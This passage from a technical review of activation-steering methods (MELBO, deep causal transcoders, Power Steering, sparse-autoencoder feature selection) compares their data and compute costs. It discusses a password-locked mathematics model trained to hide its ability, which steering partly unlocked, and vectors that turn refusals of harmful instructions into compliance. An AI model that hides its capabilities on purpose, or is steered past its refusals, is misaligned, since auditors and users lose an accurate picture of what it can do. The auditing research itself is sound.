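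Adapters can also search by their effect on the model's output instead of on a later layer. In one experiment of this kind, a researcher attached adapters to all 48 layers of Qwen1.5-14B and trained them to minimise

$$-\alpha\,D(P, Q) - \beta \log Q(y),$$

with $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Here $P$ and $Q$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the adapted model, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different they are, and $y$ is a token drawn from $Q$. The first term pushes the adapted model away from the original. With that term alone, the model spread its probability over so many tokens that it wrote gibberish. The second term rewards confident predictions, so it does a job that MELBO leaves to the choice of $R$.

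The researcher trained 20 such sets of adapters and turned each into a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations between the adapted and original models. To check whether the vectors had the same effects as the adapters, the researcher had a language model describe how each vector and each set of adapters changed the answers to 96 new prompts, then compared the two groups of descriptions. The similarity scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

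The five highest-scoring of the 20 vectors had interpretable effects. Three steered cleanly, towards asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. Another supposedly added a third character to the conversation, but subtracting it reliably produced alliterative poetry. The fifth made the model mention more often that it was an AI. One set of adapters outside the top five made the model rude almost everywhere, yet its vector scored 0.80 and did not reproduce the rudeness. A vector can therefore score fairly high without reproducing the main effect, so the count of five depends on the chosen cutoff.

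This search also relied on its prompts more than one would expect from its objective. The researcher wrote them to draw out unguarded talk, with settings such as drunk friends at three in the morning, and this may well have affected which behaviours the adapters found.

### Starting from differences in behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts with differences that the model already shows and looks for the underlying concepts that would have to change for the model to respond differently, without needing anyone to label those concepts.

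The running example is a model that predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually outputs "yes" for doctors and "no" for painters, but for middle-income jobs it outputs "yes" more often for men than for women. Clustering the biographies by the model's probability of "yes" gives four classes. A small network then compresses the model's final-layer activations into two numbers per biography, under two requirements.

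The two numbers must predict the class. In addition, for each pair of classes $k$ and $l$, there must be some text in each whose numbers differ in only one coordinate. If $\hat z_i$ and $\hat z_j$ are the compressed versions of texts from classes $k$ and $l$, training minimises

$$\min_{i,j}\ \|\hat z_j - \hat z_i - \hat\delta_{kl}\|^2,$$

where $\hat\delta_{kl}$ is a learned shift with a single non-zero entry. Moving from a man with a middle-income job to a woman with one should change only the gender coordinate. Moving from a middle to a high income should change only the occupation coordinate. Without this requirement, any rotated mixture of the two could predict the classes equally well. Goyal and colleagues prove that, if the true concepts have this one-at-a-time structure and determine the behaviour through a log-linear rule, the method recovers them up to their order and scale.

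They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers that followed the pattern in the example, so they knew the true concepts. A disentanglement score of 1 means that each learned number tracks at most one concept. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86, and the same network without the one-coordinate requirement scored at most 0.05. Public sparse autoencoders scored at most 0.49 with the two features that best predicted the behaviour, and at most 0.76 with features chosen using the true concept labels. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite even, because the autoencoders were not trained to predict this behaviour.

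The method needs more human input than MELBO does. Someone has to choose the question and the texts, and decide that the probability of "yes" is the behaviour to explain, although the classes can then come from the model's own probabilities. The method is therefore better suited to explaining a known behaviour than to discovering an unexpected one. Goyal and colleagues leave steering with these concepts to future work, so how well they would steer is unknown.

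## Factoring the map between layers into many directions

MELBO finds its vectors one at a time, and each can take hundreds of steps of gradient ascent. Two later methods find many vectors at once by analyzing the map from source-layer perturbations to target-layer changes. Mack's deep causal transcoders, from December 2024, fit a small network to this map. Power Steering, from 2026, uses only the map's linear part.

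### The map and its Jacobian

Adding a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at the source layer changes the target-layer activations by some vector $\Delta_{i,t}(\theta)$ at each token $t$ of each prompt $i$. Mack averages these changes over all tokens and prompts into a single vector, $\bar\Delta(\theta)$. MELBO measures the length of each change before adding them up, so opposite changes at two tokens both count in MELBO but cancel in Mack's average.

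The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of this map at $\theta = 0$. Its entry $J_{ab}$ gives the rate at which coordinate $a$ of the target layer responds to coordinate $b$ of the perturbation, so for small perturbations $\bar\Delta(\theta) \approx J\theta$. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition,

$$J = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the input directions $v_j$ (the right singular vectors) have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions $u_j$ (the left singular vectors). A small push along $v_j$ moves the target layer along $u_j$, magnified by the singular value $s_j$.

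To see why $v_1$ has the largest first-order effect, write a perturbation of length 1 as $\theta = \sum_j c_j v_j$, so that the squares of the $c_j$ sum to 1. Then

$$\|J\theta\|^2 = \sum_j s_j^2 c_j^2.$$

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, and it is largest when all the weight is on $v_1$. Among directions at right angles to $v_1$, $v_2$ gives the largest value, and so on. *An exploration of the J lens* applies the same decomposition to the map from a layer to the model's output scores, which gives steering directions ordered by their effect on those scores.

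A few directions may account for much of how later activations respond to changes in earlier ones. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) computed Jacobians for the layers of Gemma-2-2B on random samples and found a sharp peak in the top singular values, with similar profiles across samples. However, each Jacobian describes a single layer, and steering searches usually span ten or more.

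### When singular vectors mix two features

Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, but the directions a model uses may not be. Suppose the layers in between respond to two input directions, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.5, 0.866)$, which are 60 degrees apart. Each moves the target layer along its own output direction, the two outputs are orthogonal, and both effects are equally strong. With the outputs as coordinate axes, the Jacobian is

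$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its top right singular vector is $(0.866, 0.5)$, at 30 degrees, halfway between the true directions. A push of length 1 along it produces 0.866 of each effect, a total change of length 1.22. The same push along $a_1$ produces 1 of the first effect and 0.5 of the second, a total change of length 1.12. The mixture produces a larger change because it triggers both features at once. The second singular vector, at −60 degrees, turns the first feature up and the second down.

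The true pairs of directions and the singular pairs multiply out to the same matrix, so the first derivatives cannot determine which pairs are the true ones, even with more data.

The response to larger perturbations can separate them. Suppose each effect grows exponentially with the push along its direction:

$$\bar\Delta(\theta) = \big(e^{\langle a_1, \theta\rangle} - 1,\ \ e^{\langle a_2, \theta\rangle} - 1\big).$$

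For small perturbations, this has the same Jacobian as before. With a perturbation of length 1, the halfway direction still has the largest effect, with a squared length of 3.79 compared with 3.37 for $a_1$. With a perturbation of length 3, the squared length of the effect is 309 for the halfway direction and 376 for $a_1$, because the exponential now makes the effect larger when the push is concentrated on one feature. At this length, the best directions are within three degrees of the true ones.

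### Three versions of the transcoder

A deep causal transcoder approximates the map with a network that has one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\, \sigma(\langle v_j, \theta\rangle)\, u_j.$$

Each unit measures how far the perturbation points along an input direction $v_j$, applies the function $\sigma$, and shifts the target layer's activations along an output direction $u_j$ with strength $\alpha_j$. Both directions have length 1. The network represents an ensemble of the simple circuits in Mack's hypothesis, and its input directions serve as steering vectors.

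One could fit the network to the effects of random perturbations, but these are nearly at right angles to every important direction, so it would take a very large number of them to learn anything. Mack instead matches the derivatives of the network at zero to those of the real map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, \big\| R^k T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)} \big\|^2.$$

Here $T^{(k)}$ contains all the $k$-th derivatives of the real map, so $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian, and $\hat T^{(k)}$ contains those of the network. The steering strength $R$ determines how much the higher derivatives count. Mack tried three functions for $\sigma$:

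| Version | $\sigma(x)$ | Derivatives it fits | When it recovers the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | First | They are exactly orthogonal and differ in strength |
| Quadratic | $x^2$ | Second | They are not too similar |
| Exponential | $e^x - 1$ | All | Plausibly when they are not too similar, but without a proof |

The conditions in the last column assume that the map is a sum of such units. The linear version amounts to a singular value decomposition of $J$, so it can return at most one direction per coordinate of the residual stream, or 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Mack used. If the model stores features in superposition, it has many more feature directions than that.

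In theory, the quadratic version can recover around $4096^{1.5}$ directions, or about 260,000, but the algorithm with that guarantee is far too slow to use on a language model. Mack used a faster algorithm that is guaranteed to recover far fewer than 4,096.

The linear and quadratic versions also leave the sign of $v_j$ undetermined, because flipping the signs of both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves a linear unit unchanged, and squaring removes the sign of its input. An exponential unit responds strongly at only one end of its direction, so the exponential version also determines the sign. A person still has to find out how steering toward that end changes the model's text.

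### Importance minus similarity

For the exponential version, expanding the squares in the loss turns the problem into maximising

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \big\langle u_j, \bar\Delta(R v_j)\big\rangle \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \alpha_j \alpha_k \langle u_j, u_k\rangle \big(e^{\langle v_j, v_k\rangle} - 1\big).$$

This is exact if the Taylor series of the map converges for perturbations of length $R$. The first sum, which Mack calls causal importance, measures how far a push of length $R$ along $v_j$ moves the target layer along $u_j$. For a given $v_j$, the best $u_j$ points in the direction of the change in the target layer, and the importance is then the length of that change. Training a transcoder with only one unit is therefore a search for the same vector as in MELBO, apart from the averaging over tokens.

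The second sum is a similarity penalty, which stops the network from counting the same effect twice. It applies to pairs of units with both similar input directions and similar output directions. Two units with similar input directions but orthogonal output directions incur no penalty, so the objective allows features like the two in the example.

Mack's training method, orthogonalised gradient iteration, maximises the importance directly and replaces the penalty with a cruder device:

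1. Start with rough input directions. Multiply the target-layer activations by a random matrix that reduces them to 32 numbers, and take the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian of those numbers. This costs 32 backward passes through the layers instead of 4,096.
2. Make the input directions orthogonal to one another.
3. For every unit, compute the gradient of the causal importance. The gradient for $u_j$ is the change $\bar\Delta(R v_j)$ itself, and a backward pass gives the gradient for $v_j$.
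4. Replace each $u_j$ and $v_j$ with its gradient, scaled to length 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually about ten times.
6. Solve a system of linear equations for the strengths $\alpha_j$.

Step 4 replaces the vector outright, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would take a small step along the gradient. Replacement makes sense because, at a peak of the importance among vectors of length 1, the gradient points in the same direction as the vector. If the iteration converges, it converges to a vector with this property, but convergence isn't guaranteed.

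The method orthogonalises the directions at the start of each round but not at the end, so the final directions need not be orthogonal. In the two-feature example with $R = 3$, suppose the vectors start at 20 and 110 degrees and each round updates the outputs first. The first vector moves to 14, 8 and 4 degrees over three rounds and settles at about 3. In each round, step 2 turns the second vector to a right angle with the first, and the gradient then brings it back to about 60 degrees. The final pair is close to the true directions of 0 and 60 degrees, which an orthogonal pair could not match.

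Mack orthogonalises only the input directions, because orthogonalising the output directions too made training less stable and the vectors less interesting. A possible reason is that many separate directions at the source layer lead to a smaller number of effects at the target layer.

### Calibrating the strength

In the example, $R = 1$ was too small to separate the features. A very large $R$ would put most of the weight on high-order derivatives, which are probably noisy. Mack therefore looks for a value at which the map is clearly non-linear but not yet erratic. The calibration draws random directions $w$ of length 1, sums the squared distances between the real change $\bar\Delta(Rw)$ and the linear prediction $R\,Jw$, and increases $R$ until the sum reaches a preset value $\lambda$.

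This replaces one setting with another, but Mack found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters when the source and target layers were ten apart. The same value gave similar results on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with twice as many layers, with the source and target still at layers 10 and 20. One vector made the larger model interpret "identity theft" as a term from music theory.

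The rule is less general than a fixed $\lambda$ suggests. Mack's formula, as written, does not normalize the total, so it depends on the number of random directions and the size of the activations. On a Mistral model with unusual safety training, the calibrated $R$ was too small to have a meaningful effect, and Mack multiplied it by four. The procedure therefore gives a starting value for $R$, which someone still has to check against the text the model produces.

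### Speed and a locked mathematics model

With 512 units and ten rounds, training takes 5,120 backward passes, only a quarter more than computing an exact Jacobian with 4,096 rows. MELBO's optimiser, by comparison, needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Mack reports learning 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor. Training many units together also helps convergence, since the importance rose erratically with 8 units but smoothly with 512.

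Mack tested the method on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability was known in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-Math-7B to imitate a much weaker model on mathematics questions unless the prompt contained a password. It answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly with the password and 3 per cent without it. Mack trained an exponential transcoder with the standard settings on eight questions without the password, then used 32 other questions with known answers to choose the best of the 512 vectors.

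On 100 test questions, steering with this vector raised accuracy from 3 to 23 per cent. With so few questions, the margin of error on the steered accuracy is wide, roughly 16 to 32 per cent, but the increase is far too large to be chance. The model certainly had the ability, so this is good evidence that the search can reach a hidden capability. However, steering closed only 32 per cent of the gap between the locked and unlocked model, and an auditor who didn't know that the model was hiding mathematical ability would have had no reason to choose this vector.

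Mack compared how well the best vector from each version worked on new prompts. The exponential version did best, followed fairly closely by the quadratic version and the linear version with the random 32-number projection. The linear version with the full Jacobian did far worse. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the exponential version as a baseline, also describes it as superior to the quadratic and linear versions. For finding one prominent behaviour, Mack recommends trying the projected linear version first because it needs the least computation. But that version can supply at most 32 useful directions, so a search for as many behaviours as possible needs the exponential version.

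### Power Steering

*Power Steering* computes the singular vectors without forming the Jacobian. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by $J^\top J$ and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along $v_j$ by $s_j^2$, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates.

In the two-feature example, the squared singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. A vector that starts at the true direction $a_1$, at 0 degrees, is at 19, 26 and 29 degrees after one, two and three rounds. The iteration moves it away from the true direction and toward the halfway one.

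To find several singular vectors, the method runs the iteration on a group of vectors and makes them orthogonal after each round. Five rounds were enough for every model and layer pair tested. Each round takes three passes through the model, which gives the stated total of about 15 forward passes per layer pair. This total seems to count all the vectors in the group as one batch.

The method needs little enough computation that a researcher can try every pair of layers. For one prompt on Qwen3-8B, finding 12 vectors per pair took about half an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. The next step was to add each vector and measure how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Text was generated only for pairs with at least one vector that produced a divergence above 0.5.

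This filter saved a lot of reading, but a high divergence sometimes came only from a change of formatting, or from one nonsensical token before the usual answer. The target layer seemed to matter less than the source layer. With layer 14 as the source, the top vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

The best steering strength depended on the layer. Most experiments added every vector at a length of 10, but MLP outputs in Qwen3-8B are about 50 times longer in some layers than in others. Vectors at early layers therefore produced incoherent text, while those at late layers had too little effect. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream at the source layer fixed both problems.

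The most interesting vector was sometimes one with a smaller singular value. One prompt asked the model to write a letter as a Victorian lighthouse keeper to his estranged daughter. A low-ranked vector made the model refuse, sometimes in the keeper's voice. The refusals did not appear in every answer, but they also occurred on similar role-play prompts. The mapping tested only one sign of each vector, so it probably missed some behaviours.

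In the comparison on Qwen3-14B, MELBO and Power Steering both used source layer 7 and target layer 32. In the later test on seven sets of questions, Power Steering came close to MELBO with a fraction of the compute. Ayyub and Strand also found in that test that vectors from both methods transferred better between sets than difference-in-means vectors did. A variant that summed the Jacobians of 32 prompts did about as well in the earlier test as the one-prompt version, so more prompts did not make the vectors noticeably more general.

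### Did the Jacobian fail in 2024?

These results are hard to reconcile with Mack's, where the full Jacobian did worst by a wide margin. The two comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Mack's comparison | *Power Steering* comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen3-14B |
| Layers | 10 to 20 | 7 to 32 |
| Jacobian | Of the average change over tokens and prompts | Of the changes at every token of one prompt |
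| Task | Complying with a request instead of refusing it | Choosing between two printed answers |
| Main score | Preference between two opening words | Preference between two answer letters |
| Vectors kept | 256, each with both signs | 12 |

The scoring methods are similar, since each measures the model's preference between two possible next tokens. The number of vectors can't explain the difference either, because Mack kept more of them and then chose the best using separate prompts, which should have helped the full Jacobian.

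The tasks differ more, since a small intervention may be enough to change the model's choice between two printed answers, while a refusal can be harder to overturn. But *Power Steering* also changed refusals on Qwen3-8B, and the top singular vector was enough from several source layers. *Power Steering* had many more chances to find a pair of layers that worked, because its map covered all pairs, whereas Mack used one.

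Mack blames the assumption that features are orthogonal, but this doesn't explain the gap between the two linear versions, because the projected one also returns orthogonal vectors and came close to the exponential version. Cancellation between tokens doesn't explain it either, because both linear versions used the same average over tokens. A random projection normally gives a noisy estimate of the leading singular directions, so it would be odd for it to work much better than the exact calculation.

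Another possibility is a simple mistake. In the written algorithm for the full Jacobian, Mack assigns the left singular vectors to the input side, but the loss function requires the right singular vectors there. This may only be a misprint, but if the code did the same, the experiment steered the source layer with directions that belong to the target layer. Rerunning the test with the right singular vectors would settle the question.

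Mack had also seen a linear method fail in an earlier test that didn't use this algorithm. For one prompt on Qwen-1.8B, the first few eigenvectors of the second-derivative matrix of MELBO's objective at zero had no interesting effect at any length. That matrix equals $2J^\top J$, with the changes at each token kept separate, so its eigenvectors are the vectors *Power Steering* computes.

In that case, looking at only a few vectors may have contributed to the failure. *Power Steering* selected the ninth of its 12 candidate vectors on Qwen3-14B. After about the first five, the singular values are nearly equal, so individual vectors are noisy mixtures of one another, yet some of these mixtures steer well. The small 2023 model and the choice of layers could also explain the failure.

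If the score for the full Jacobian is unreliable, the rest of Mack's comparison agrees with the 2026 results. In both, a linear method found a single vector that steered nearly as well as the best from a non-linear search. The transcoder's main advantage, separating features that overlap, would hardly show up in either comparison, because both score only the best vector. In the two-feature example, pushing along the halfway vector affects each feature 87 per cent as much as pushing along that feature's true direction. In a test that measures one behaviour, the halfway vector would score almost as highly as the true direction, and the test would not detect that it also triggers the other behaviour.

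## How much labelled data a dictionary or a search saves

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder once for a given model and layer, and can then reuse its dictionary for any number of behaviours. A new behaviour needs no labels only if the dictionary contains a suitable feature and the user can find it, set its strength and trust its effect without labelling anything.

### Concepts the dictionary lacks

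Training gives a concept its own feature only if doing so lowers the loss, and the reduction depends on how often the concept occurs. Suppose a concept is present at a fraction $p$ of tokens, where it adds a direction of length 1 in the amount $c$, and no other feature captures it. Without a feature, each of those tokens adds $c^2$ to the loss. With a feature and an L1 penalty, the best activation is $c - \lambda/2$, as shown earlier, and the token adds only $\lambda c - \lambda^2/4$. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is

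$$p\left(c^2 - \lambda c + \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = p\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

If the concept never occurs in the training text, $p$ is zero and so is the reduction in loss, however much the concept would affect the model's behaviour. Rare concepts are also less likely to get a feature when the number of features is limited. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with $c = 2$ at one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.00225. A much stronger concept, with $c = 10$ at one token in a million, lowers it by only 0.00009. If there is room for only one more feature, it will represent the weaker but more common concept.

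Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Concepts more common in the training data were more likely to have a feature. A larger dictionary would fill some of these gaps, but it wouldn't help with a behaviour that never appears in the training text. Somebody could add examples of the behaviour, but they would first have to label text to find them.

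Common concepts can be missing from a dictionary too. Wong and colleagues found few features specific to English in the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, and the strongest was hardly active. When they removed the two strongest Portuguese features at each layer from the residual stream, the model became worse at predicting Portuguese text but not other languages. Removing the English features had almost no effect at most layers. They suspect the model mixes English with general concepts, which would spread English over many features.

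A user who searches the descriptions and finds nothing suitable can't easily tell whether the feature is missing or just badly described. To find out, the user has to test the features on labelled texts.

### Labels needed to choose features

In the best case, choosing a feature takes very few labels. Suppose one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 tracks the behaviour perfectly, and each of the others agrees with each label half the time by chance. A useless feature then matches all of $n$ labels with probability $2^{-n}$. Since 16,384 is $2^{14}$, the expected number of useless features that match every label is $2^{14-n}$. This number is 16 with 10 labels and 0.016 with 20. A dictionary eight times as large would need three more labels for the same result.

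Real features track behaviours less closely, so choosing them takes many more labelled examples. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) has a model answer benchmark questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and records how active each feature was as the model wrote. The main version of the method takes the feature from each layer whose activation correlates most strongly with right answers and adds these features together.

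Cho and colleagues give 100 examples as the minimum for their method and 4,000 as the number for stable performance. With 4,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the method raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five runs. They had only 108 examples for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Refusals rose from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent on average, but the standard deviation was 8.8 points.

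Chance correlations may explain why so many examples are needed. In a sample of $n$ examples, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, positive or negative. Among 16,384 unrelated features, the largest correlation would be about $3.9/\sqrt{n}$ if the features were independent of each other, which is 0.37 with 108 examples and 0.06 with 4,000. Two features that Cho and colleagues list for a bias benchmark have correlations of about 0.43, so with 100 examples even features as good as these would barely exceed the largest correlation expected by chance.

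Cho and colleagues say their method needs no contrastive data. Nobody has to write contrast pairs, but marking answers right or wrong is still a form of behaviour labelling, which an answer key makes easy. The labels also prevent damage. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the marks at random, the chosen features reduced MMLU accuracy to 6 per cent. This is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, although they call it close to chance. The steered model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

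With the same 4,000 marked answers, a difference-in-means vector scored 55.1 per cent on MMLU. The gap of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation between runs, so the dictionary made little difference on this benchmark. On HarmBench the vector did much worse than the features. It averaged 43.1 per cent, which is below the unsteered model, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Features may need fewer examples than a difference in means. The vector may also have been too strong, since a count of changed answers found that all 132 of its changes were for the worse.

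Other methods use labels both to choose features and to train a vector. *SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 positive and negative film reviews written by GPT-4o-mini. It picked the 128 features whose activations differed most between the two groups, narrowed these down using the weights of 50 classifiers, and trained a steering vector on only the remaining features. On Llama 3.1 8B, this vector made the model continue a negative review positively 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 45.6 per cent for a difference-in-means vector.

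Without the last step, success fell to 13.7 per cent, barely above the unsteered model's 12.3 per cent, so using labels only to choose features was not enough here. Part of the gap may be due to steering strength, since the vector has a length of 1 in feature space before training, while the ten largest weights of the trained vector alone give it a length of about 9. The benefit of the labels also transferred only partly to other text. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the trained vector raised success from 20.2 to 37.8 per cent, but the share of incoherent or irrelevant answers also rose, from 16.7 to 28.7 per cent.

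Some labels take almost no work to produce. *SAIF* (2025) looks for the features behind instructions such as "translate" or "summarise". It generates many wordings of an instruction and builds positive and negative examples from them, so nobody has to label the texts by hand. It then steers with a set of features, on the grounds that a single feature usually captures a word-level concept and not a whole instruction. This works for behaviours that a prompt can request, but a user could simply write the prompt instead.

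### Choosing with less supervision

Wong and colleagues replace half of the usual labelled data, the counterexamples, with random strings, which don't have to be collected. Other methods use text in several languages or even matching translations. Their method still needs about 100 sentences in the target language to choose features, and the number of features it selects hardly changes with more. Their tests use separate data for tuning and for the final evaluation.

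This method suits languages unusually well, because nearly every token of a German sentence is evidence of German. Features that are also active on random tokens are therefore easy to rule out. The same filter would probably work less well for flattery, because it would leave features for politeness, praise and whatever the flattering texts happened to be about. Separating these would require texts that are polite but not flattering.

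In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) chose features without any labels, though for images rather than text. They steered CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for unlabelled pictures, then amplified every feature that was active on the picture to be classified.

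Let $x$ be the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $b$ the decoder's bias, which is close to the average activation. Multiplying the active features by $\gamma$ changes the reconstruction by $(\gamma - 1)(\hat{x} - b)$. Adding $\lambda$ times this change, where $\lambda$ is now a steering scale, and writing $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$ gives

$$x' = x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x),$$

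which they scale back to the length of $x$. The last term is the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder were perfect, this term would vanish and the method would simply push each picture's activation away from the average. Anyone could do that without a dictionary. On the three main datasets, accuracy rose by between 0.9 and 4.1 percentage points.

The paper's abstract also reports a gain of up to 21.44 points from amplifying features selectively, but that experiment is not label-free. It looks up similar pictures and divides them into those that share the new picture's class and those that don't. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average feature activations, passed through the decoder. The largest gain relies on the true classes of the similar pictures. The same experiment also has a version that uses CLIP's own guesses, and one that steers with raw activations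 and no dictionary:

| Gain in accuracy on CIFAR-100, in points | With the dictionary | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| All active features amplified, no labels | 4.12 | – |
| Similar pictures, classes guessed by CLIP | 15.18 | 15.01 |
| Similar pictures, true classes | 21.44 | 20.16 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute the difference between 4.12 and 21.44 to a gap between the features that matter for reconstruction and those that matter for the task. They have good reason to expect this gap, because an autoencoder's training loss does not depend on the task. But besides selecting features, the experiment adds similar pictures and their labels, and raw activations gained almost as much from these additions. If the reconstructions were perfect, the steering vector would be a difference-in-means vector computed from the similar pictures.

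The benefit of using the dictionary instead of raw activations varied with the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, with true class labels, raw activations did better than the dictionary for both CLIP models tested. On a dataset of 200 bird species, with guessed labels, the dictionary raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while raw activations lowered it by 1 to 4. Dictionary features may therefore help most when the labels are unreliable and the classes look alike.

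### Strength and testing

Cho and colleagues avoid a search for the steering strength by adding each feature at its average activation on right answers, which they already know from choosing the features. In one run on Gemma-2-2B, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4 to 60.4 per cent and refusals of harmless requests from 2.4 to 21.9 per cent. At half the strength, the two rates were 54.6 and 9.5 per cent.

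Cho and colleagues prefer the full strength, but a developer might well choose half. A rule can supply a strength, but the developer still has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable. To see the trade-off, the developer needs a second set of labelled prompts, the harmless ones, which were not used to choose the features.

Without such a rule, tuning can take more judgements than finding the direction. The counts below are for a single behaviour:

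| | Learning | Choosing | Strength | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means in AxBench | 144 texts | 0 | 70 judged answers | 5 judged answers |
| Features matched to forum tags by Jørgensen and Hansen | 0 | At least 50 posts with the tag, plus posts without it | 400 judged answers | The same 400, split repeatedly |
| Mack's transcoder on the locked mathematics model | 0 | 32 questions with answers | 0 | 100 questions with answers |

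AxBench can manage with five test answers per concept because it averages over 500 concepts. Someone who cares about one behaviour needs far more. If a steered model succeeds on a share $q$ of $n$ test answers, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

which is at most 10 points for 100 answers and 5 points for 400. The formula contains nothing about where the vector came from, so neither a dictionary nor a search makes testing cheaper.

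### An illustrative budget

Suppose that, for a single behaviour, learning a supervised vector takes 200 labels, selecting a feature takes 20, and each approach uses 20 for tuning and 100 for testing. These numbers are invented but plausible.

| Stage | Supervised vector | Dictionary feature |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the direction | 200 | 0 |
| Choosing the direction | 0 | 20 |
| Setting the strength | 20 | 20 |
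| Testing | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 320 | 140 |

The dictionary saves 180 of the 320 labels, or 56 per cent. The saving is 90 per cent if we count only the labels used to get the direction, which fall from 200 to 20. Even a perfect description, which would make the 20 selection labels unnecessary, would raise the total saving to only 62.5 per cent.

The saving depends mostly on how many labels the supervised vector needs. If it needed 1,000 instead of 200, the dictionary would save 87.5 per cent. If it needed only 50, the dictionary would save 30 labels out of 170, or 18 per cent.

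### How many contrast pairs are enough

There is no single number of pairs that suffices, because it depends on how much the pairs differ from one another. Let $\mu$ be the length of the difference vector that an unlimited supply of pairs would give, and let $\sigma$ be the typical distance of a single pair's difference from it. If the deviations are independent and point in many directions, averaging $N$ pairs gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the ideal one is roughly

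$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(N\mu^2)}}.$$

| Pairs | $\sigma = 3\mu$ | $\sigma = 10\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Going from 50 to 200 pairs hardly changes the direction if the pairs are fairly consistent, but changes it a good deal if they are noisy. A user can check which case applies, without further labels, by computing a vector from each half of the pairs and comparing the two. This comparison tests only whether the direction is stable. The vector may still fail to steer, or may reflect an incidental difference that all the pairs share.

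Published set sizes are a poor guide to how many examples are needed, since researchers may use more than the minimum. *Power Steering* computed its comparison vector from 150 prompts. In Templeton and colleagues' small comparison, one or two examples usually didn't give a useful vector.

### Counting labels for a perturbation search

The learning stage of a perturbation search needs very little data. Mack compared the three versions of the transcoder on refusals using training sets of 2 to 16 harmful instructions, and the number of instructions made little difference. This stage didn't require anyone to write or judge answers, but someone had to select instructions that a model would normally refuse.

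Mack used 32 harmful instructions, including those used to learn the vectors, to choose among the 512 vectors. He ranked them by how much more likely each made the model to begin with "Sure" than with "Sorry". A program can easily compute this score for any number of vectors, but the score works only for refusals. Someone had to know in advance that refusal was the behaviour of interest and choose two words that reveal it.

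On the locked mathematics model, choosing and testing took 132 questions with known answers, about as many labels as the dictionary needs in the illustrative budget. The search also makes separate test questions more important, because it offers so many candidates. Suppose none of the 512 vectors had any effect, and with each one the model still answered 3 per cent of questions correctly, independently of the others. About one vector would get at least 5 of the 32 validation questions right by luck, an apparent accuracy of 16 per cent or more.

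If there is no score for the behaviour, people have to read the outputs. Reading one answer for each of 512 vectors takes 512 judgements, which is more than the supervised budget in the example. A search is therefore an inefficient way to find a vector for a behaviour that somebody can already describe. It makes more sense for behaviours that nobody has thought of, since no one can write contrast pairs for those. The same reading covers every behaviour that the vectors bring out.

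### When a dictionary pays for itself

Training a dictionary requires no behaviour labels, but it does require a lot of computing. Potts estimated that the Gemma Scope collection cost more than $200,000. If each behaviour saves 180 labels, as in the example, and each label costs a dollar, the collection pays for itself after about 1,100 behaviours. If a language model supplies the labels for a cent each, the collection pays for itself after about 110,000 behaviours. A single dictionary costs far less than a collection that covers many layers and several models, so someone who needs only one would break even much sooner.

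Users who download a public dictionary don't have to train one. Cho and colleagues ran their whole procedure on 4,000 questions in about nine minutes, using one consumer graphics card. The finished vectors work without the autoencoder and slow the model down by less than 0.1 per cent.

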